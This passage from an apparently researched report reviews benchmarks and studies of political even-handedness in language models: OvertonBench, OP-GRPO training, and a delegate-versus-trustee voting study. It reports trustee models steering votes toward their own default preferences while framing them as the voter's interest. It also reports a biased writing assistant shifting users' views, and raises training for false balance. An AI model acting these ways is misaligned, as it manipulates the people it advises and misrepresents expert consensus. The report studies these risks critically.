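Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. It agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. Agreement between models is weak evidence that the grades are right, because models often make the same mistakes.

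Companies also have a commercial reason to care about these scores. An executive order of July 2025 barred "woke" AI from US federal contracts. According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the order requires systems the government buys to demonstrate "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". These requirements can conflict when a party disputes something most experts accept. A model that reports economists' view of tariffs meets the truth-seeking requirement, but an official who supports tariffs may call it partisan. A supplier could avoid that complaint by training its model to give false balance.

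### Do people feel represented?

Most political disputes have more than two sides. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, introduced OvertonBench, which measures how many of the public's views an answer represents. They recruited about 1,200 people in the United States and chose 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on values more broadly. Each person answered three questions, so each question had about sixty respondents. The procedure for a question was:

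1. Each person writes a short answer, then rates how well replies from eight models represent their view, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
2. Each person votes on whether they agree with at least ten of the other participants' answers.
3. A program groups people who voted alike, and treats each group as a viewpoint.
4. A reply covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4.

The score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over all questions. Another version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

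Suppose sixty people rate a reply about the minimum wage. The thirty who oppose a rise give it an average of 3.2, the twenty-four who support one give it 4.3, and the six who want different minimums for each region give it 4.1. The reply covers two of the three viewpoints, so it scores 0.67. Its weighted score is 0.50, because it doesn't represent the thirty opponents, who are half the people.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, and their weighted scores averaged 0.48. Counting every viewpoint that at least one of the eight covered would still give a score of only 0.69. On the full set of questions, almost no model beat a hypothetical reply that represented only the largest group. A threshold below 4 would raise all these scores, though the researchers found that the models' ranking stayed stable when they changed the threshold.

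OvertonBench scores models on how many viewpoints their answers cover, which is different from neutrality. OpenAI's o4-mini covered the most viewpoints on the political questions, but an earlier study that used some of the same questions ranked it the second most politically slanted model. Meta says Llama 4 responds with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but Llama 3.3 scored higher on OvertonBench.

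Because the viewpoints come from the public, a view can count without any expert support. If the six people in the example wanted regional minimums because they believed no minimum wage had ever put anyone out of work, the reply might lose their approval by correcting them, which would lower its score from 0.67 to 0.33. Small groups are also unreliable. On a gun-control question, one of the six viewpoints belonged to about 5 percent of participants, or roughly three people.

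Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity as well as coverage. Validity is the share of the views in a reply that appear in a reference set of views people hold or consider defensible. If a reply lists ten views, including three of the four in the set, its coverage is 75 percent but its validity is 30 percent. They also suggest using different reference sets for different groups, so a developer could score a reply against the public's views and again against the positions of a panel of economists.

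Asking people to rate every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict their ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the predicted and human scores, but each comparison used predicted ratings for only one model and human ratings for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores on the political questions, the correlation with the human ranking is about 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, ranked first in Gemini's predictions but seventh in the human ratings. The method also still needs data from people, because Gemini's prompt included each person's written answer and their ratings of other replies.

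*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a later benchmark, PluralEval, which also measures coverage of the public's opinions. It collects opinions from natural crowd discussions and has a model judge which of them a reply expresses.

### Training a model to cover more views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to give several perspectives without being asked. Their method, OP-GRPO, works as follows:

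1. Collect descriptions of social situations, each with at least five perspectives. A language model had written these perspectives, and people had reviewed them.
2. Have the model write several responses to each situation, each with a list of perspectives and a summary.
3. Use a second model to match the listed perspectives with the reference ones, pairing each with at most one other.
4. Reward responses that cover more of the reference perspectives and repeat themselves less.
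5. Adjust the model to make responses with above-average rewards more likely.

Leaving aside the stepped scale used in training, the reward is

1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + up to 0.2 for format

If a response lists four perspectives, two of them nearly the same, and matches three of five references, its coverage is 0.6 and its uniqueness is 0.75. It earns 0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125, plus any points for format.

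The uniqueness reward kept the model from padding its answers. Without it, responses grew longer as training went on. But when Fu and colleagues gave uniqueness as much weight as coverage, the score for covering five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

On test situations like those used in training, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 27.3 before training, when prompted to give several perspectives, and 47.2 after training, without such a prompt. The much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with a prompt. Training also raised Qwen3-8B's score on OvertonBench questions from 0.337 to 0.428, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441, with another model as judge. The training therefore helped on unfamiliar questions, but the trained model's lead on the first test probably came partly from learning what the reference perspectives usually look like.

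None of the three rewards depends on whether a perspective is true or how many experts hold it. To train a policy adviser this way, a developer would need references based on experts' reasons, and a separate penalty for misstating how much support each view has.

### Voting in someone's long-term interest

An adviser could also try to work out which policy would be best for the user. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares a trustee, which votes for what it judges to be in the person's interest, with a delegate, which votes as the person would.

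The researchers had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters. They then asked four models to vote for each one on contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and on five topics with strong expert consensus, such as vaccination and free trade. As a delegate, the model predicted the voter's choice. As a trustee, it estimated how good each outcome would be for the voter, and a formula combined the estimates. In one version,

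value = α × short-term value + (1 − α) × long-term value

Suppose a model rates a minimum-wage rise for a voter at 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rates keeping the wage unchanged at 55 and 50. If α, the weight on the short term, is 0.9, the rise scores 43 and keeping the wage unchanged scores 54.5, so the trustee votes no. If α is 0.1, the scores are 67 and 50.5, and the trustee votes yes.

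When models voted as trustees, for whom the long term counted most, their votes on contested policies moved towards their default answer, the one they gave when no voter was mentioned. GPT-4o's agreement with its default answer rose from 63 percent as a delegate to 83 percent as a trustee, and Claude Sonnet's rose from 57 to 72 percent. On the minimum wage, agreement rose from about two-thirds to at least 95 percent for three models but fell from 36 to 28 percent for Claude Sonnet.

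The change was largest for voters who disagreed with the model's answers. Agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 19 to 62 percent among Republican profiles and fell from 92 to 86 percent among Democratic profiles.

On the consensus topics, trustee votes generally moved closer to the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. GPT-4o mini was an exception, partly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

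Fulay and colleagues describe a trade-off between following expert consensus and introducing the model's biases. But every model's default answer matched the consensus on all five topics, so the trustees may have moved towards their own defaults in both cases and agreed with experts only because the defaults did. Testing topics on which a model's default contradicts the experts would show whether trustees follow the experts or their defaults. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the trustee votes would have served them better.

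An official who consults an AI adviser risks being given the adviser's own policy preference as a conclusion about the official's interests. Stating the formula's weights would help, but the model also supplies the estimates being weighted, so its preference could still affect the conclusion.

### Balance is easier to score than accuracy

Most of these tests reward an answer for including several views, and few check whether it describes expert opinion correctly.

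| Test | What it rewards | Does expert opinion affect the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | Arguments from left and right | No |
| OpenAI | Avoiding five faults | Only if the grader considers it when deciding which views are legitimate |
| Anthropic | Treating opposite requests alike | Not directly |
| OvertonBench | Making groups of the public feel represented | No |
| OP-GRPO | Covering reference perspectives without repetition | No |
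| Delegates and trustees | Matching expert consensus | Yes, but only on settled topics |

According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI tested four chatbots with more than 3,100 questions about the news. Their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. The 90 percent figure is hard to interpret because a wrong date and a one-sided argument both count as failures.

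The difference between presenting both sides and reporting how many experts hold each view matters when experts mostly agree. Suppose 38 of 40 economists think a tariff would raise prices. One reply gives each side a paragraph and no numbers. Another reports the 38 to 2 split and explains why the two disagree. The Washington Post's coders would count both replies as two-sided, and OvertonBench might score the first higher if the tariff's supporters felt better represented by it. A test that compared the model's stated percentages with the panel's votes would score the second higher.

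### What balanced answers do to readers

A one-sided assistant can change people's opinions even when they only want help with writing. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which Fu and colleagues cite, people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a language-model writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Both their writing and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's position.

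Balanced answers may avoid this, but they risk false balance. Their effect on trust is uncertain. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is useful for learning only if people trust it to be objective. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the relationship between representation and trust to future research. People who feel that a reply represents their view might trust it more, even if it is inaccurate.

A developer could test this by randomly giving officials one of three replies to the same question: a recommendation, an unweighted account of both sides, or an account that includes the experts' split. Before and after reading, the officials would state their position, estimate how many economists support the policy, and say how much they trust the adviser. A good reply should bring their estimates closer to the real split and raise their trust only when its claims are accurate. To check the effect on trust,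 the developer could put an error in some replies and tell the officials about it afterwards.
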